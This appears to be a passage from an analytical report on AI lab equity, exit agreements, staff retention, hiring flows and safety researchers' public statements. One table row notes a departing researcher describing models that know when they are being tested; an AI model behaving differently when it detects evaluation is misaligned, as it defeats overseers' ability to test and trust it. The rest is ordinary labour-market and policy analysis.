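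Equity can also make staff independent. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can resign, criticise the company or spend years on research that nobody will pay for. Unvested equity gives staff a reason to stay, because they lose it when they leave. The invented employee above has about $1.8 million in vested options but would give up almost $2 million more by leaving now. The balance will shift towards independence in early 2027, when staff can sell much more. If wealth leads safety researchers to leave, as key inventors left the companies in Bernstein's study after those companies went public, more departures should follow then.

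Staff can also give shares away. Anthropic matches donations three-to-one for employees who joined before 17 May 2024, on up to half of their vested shares, and one-to-one for later arrivals, on up to a quarter. Many of the early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, and some will probably give to AI safety. Giving 1% of the $232 billion to AI safety would provide about $2.3 billion before any match, over thirty times what Open Philanthropy spent on it in 2022. The proportion of a lab's staff working on safety could then fall while its employees paid for a large expansion of safety research elsewhere.

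### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade any mention of its existence. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that April, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. In June it said current and former staff could take part in share sales on equal terms. This mattered because a company that decides who may sell private shares can punish critics by stopping them from selling, even if they keep their shares.

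A threat like this can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, so the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content. Some of the criticism in the following months may also have been about older events.

### Who stays and who moves

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data, calculated how many people hired at least two years earlier were still with their employer at the end of their second year. Zeki, a data company, compares how many research and advanced engineering staff each lab hires and loses, as reported by Fortune (2026).

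| Lab | Still there after two years (2025 report) | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

If people leave at a steady rate, a two-year retention rate of 80% means about 11% leave each year, and 67% means about 18% do. Neither source gives separate figures for safety staff.

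The number of hires per departure depends heavily on growth. If two labs each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 100, both keep 90% of their staff. But a lab that grows to 2,000 has to hire 1,100 people, or 11 per departure, while one that grows to 1,100 hires only 200, or 2 per departure. Anthropic's high ratio is therefore partly a result of its rapid expansion. The fall in DeepMind's ratio from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 could come from slower hiring, more departures or both.

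SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. If these ratios count people who moved, company size explains part of them, since DeepMind had about four times as many people who could leave as Anthropic did. Size doesn't explain all of the difference, so Anthropic must have offered something these engineers preferred.

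Most of the labs' recruits come from outside safety organisations. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, found in 2026 that Anthropic hired most often from Google, followed by Meta, the payments company Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's top two sources were also Google and Meta, while DeepMind most often took transfers from elsewhere in Google. Whatever its founders believed, a lab that grows this way gains many people who have spent their careers on commercial products.

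### Does a safety mission make hiring easier?

Anthropic's supporters might argue that its mission lets it hire good people for less money, or keep them longer. In 2025 Meta's Zuckerberg made personal offers to leading researchers at several labs. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match the highest offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, and said his staff were staying anyway. Leike moved to Anthropic after OpenAI's Superalignment team ended, which also suggests that some safety researchers choose an employer for its priorities.

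But staying at Anthropic also paid well. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion six months later, so an employee with $5 million in shares could expect them to be worth almost $15 million, before dilution. Turning down Meta may have cost some of these people little or nothing. The company's rule for its 2025 share sale also rewarded anyone who stayed for two years, the same period SignalFire measured. New hires may not have known about the rule in advance, though.

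DeepMind's retention rate also weakens the claim, because it was only two percentage points lower than Anthropic's even though DeepMind had neither soaring shares of its own nor Anthropic's reputation for caution. The gap could easily be chance, since Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in 2023, according to one outside estimate. DeepMind did have other ways to keep people. It reportedly barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they left, while still paying their salaries.

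Meta hired away the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, even though few companies have a clearer safety mission. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports similar departures from Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025. One co-founder went back to Meta, and two other leaders left for OpenAI. Founders get unusually large offers, however, so these cases are weak evidence about ordinary researchers.

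The best way to measure how much researchers value a lab's mission would be to compare offers made to the same person. The economist Scott Stern made a similar comparison for young biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He found that companies that let researchers publish offered them roughly a quarter less than companies that didn't. If safety researchers accepted the same discount to work on a lab's mission, $100 million would pay for about 133 of them, instead of 100 at an average cost of $1 million. That would raise the safety share of staff only if capability researchers didn't accept a similar discount.

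Any advantage Anthropic got from its mission may be shrinking. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reports that Amodei was worried about new employees who came for the pay instead of the mission. Researchers also told reporters that they cared about access to compute, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own ideas. A rich lab can offer compute more easily than a non-profit can, so even people who don't care much about pay may choose a richer lab.

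### What staff have said in public

Three researchers attracted wide attention when they resigned in 2026, and several of their colleagues spoke out without leaving.

| Person | Work | What they described | What they said about money or competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September | Training new models | Models that know when they are being tested | Pressure to race will lead labs to cut corners |
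| Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic in February | Led safeguards research | Constant pressure to set aside "what matters most" | Nothing about money |
| Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI in February | How models are built and priced; early safety policies | OpenAI began to test advertisements | Advertising will give it a reason to break its own rules |
| Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic | Leads alignment science | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Nothing about money |
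| Drake Thomas, still at Anthropic | Safety | No specific event | Would give up his equity for a slightly better chance of survival |

None of the five said a lab had cut safety posts or moved safety researchers to products. This is weak evidence that Anthropic made no large cut, because Sharma and Hubinger would probably have known about one in their own area. But neither was trying to describe how the company divides its staff.

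Coxon, whose resignation became the best known, did capability work, so his departure very slightly raised Anthropic's share of safety staff. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was real but inadequate to the pressure on it. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that his concern was about the future. His prediction about cutting corners had more to do with competition than with any investor.

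He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. He told Mills he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI but criticised that company just as strongly.

Sharma's letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, is much vaguer about the company. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself, at Anthropic and in society, how hard it was for people to act on their values. He did not attribute the "pressures" he mentioned to investors. He also listed safety work he was proud of at Anthropic, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into use. He said that he had explained his views in more detail in two internal documents, but that confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing them.

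Hitzig made the most direct argument about revenue, in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. She had seen OpenAI start to test advertisements and felt it no longer asked the questions she had joined to work on. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's published principles but worried that later ones wouldn't. Citing press reports, she wrote that OpenAI was already trying to increase its daily users. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which dropped privacy promises as its advertising business grew. The comparison gives a plausible reason for concern but isn't evidence about OpenAI's staffing.

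Hubinger and Thomas show that at least some safety staff at Anthropic could speak bluntly and keep their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem. Hindustan Times reports that Thomas wrote he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He probably meant it, but nobody can make that trade, so the statement doesn't show how he would vote on a costly delay.

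### Petitions, surveys and missing voices

The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) draws on conversations with a dozen employees across the leading labs. Six said that some staff were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. At Anthropic, one employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had only said in public what they had all been saying. Interviews with a dozen people who agreed to talk to a reporter can show that a worry exists in several companies, but not how common it is.

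In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition from July, a larger group of 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the total later passed 1,300. When the list had 1,134 names, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, about a tenth of its workforce in September. Another 191 worked at Google. Even if all of them were at DeepMind, they would be less than 5% of its staff.

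This doesn't show which labs' staff are most worried. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so employees of their labs took little risk by signing too. The statement also did not cover funding or safety staffing, and someone who wanted twice as many safety researchers might have refused to sign because they distrusted the government.

AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The survey screens out other people with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its description of the survey gives no sample size or response rate. People choose whether to take part, so the sample is not random, and those with a complaint may be more likely to respond.

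Satisfied employees are the largest group missing from this evidence. If even one in twenty of Anthropic's staff leaves in a year, that is well over a hundred people, and only a few have published their reasons. Most of the others may have left for a better job or a shorter commute. Employees who stay because they think the company handles safety well have little reason to write about it.

Some unhappy people are missing too, perhaps because they signed confidentiality agreements, hold valuable unvested shares or worry about their next job. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 selected cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which people at AI companies raised concerns anonymously. Sixteen of those cases were about safety. Outsiders can't always check what protection a company offers people who raise concerns. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025),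 OpenAI pointed to a public policy when asked about its rules, while Anthropic and xAI said that theirs were not public.
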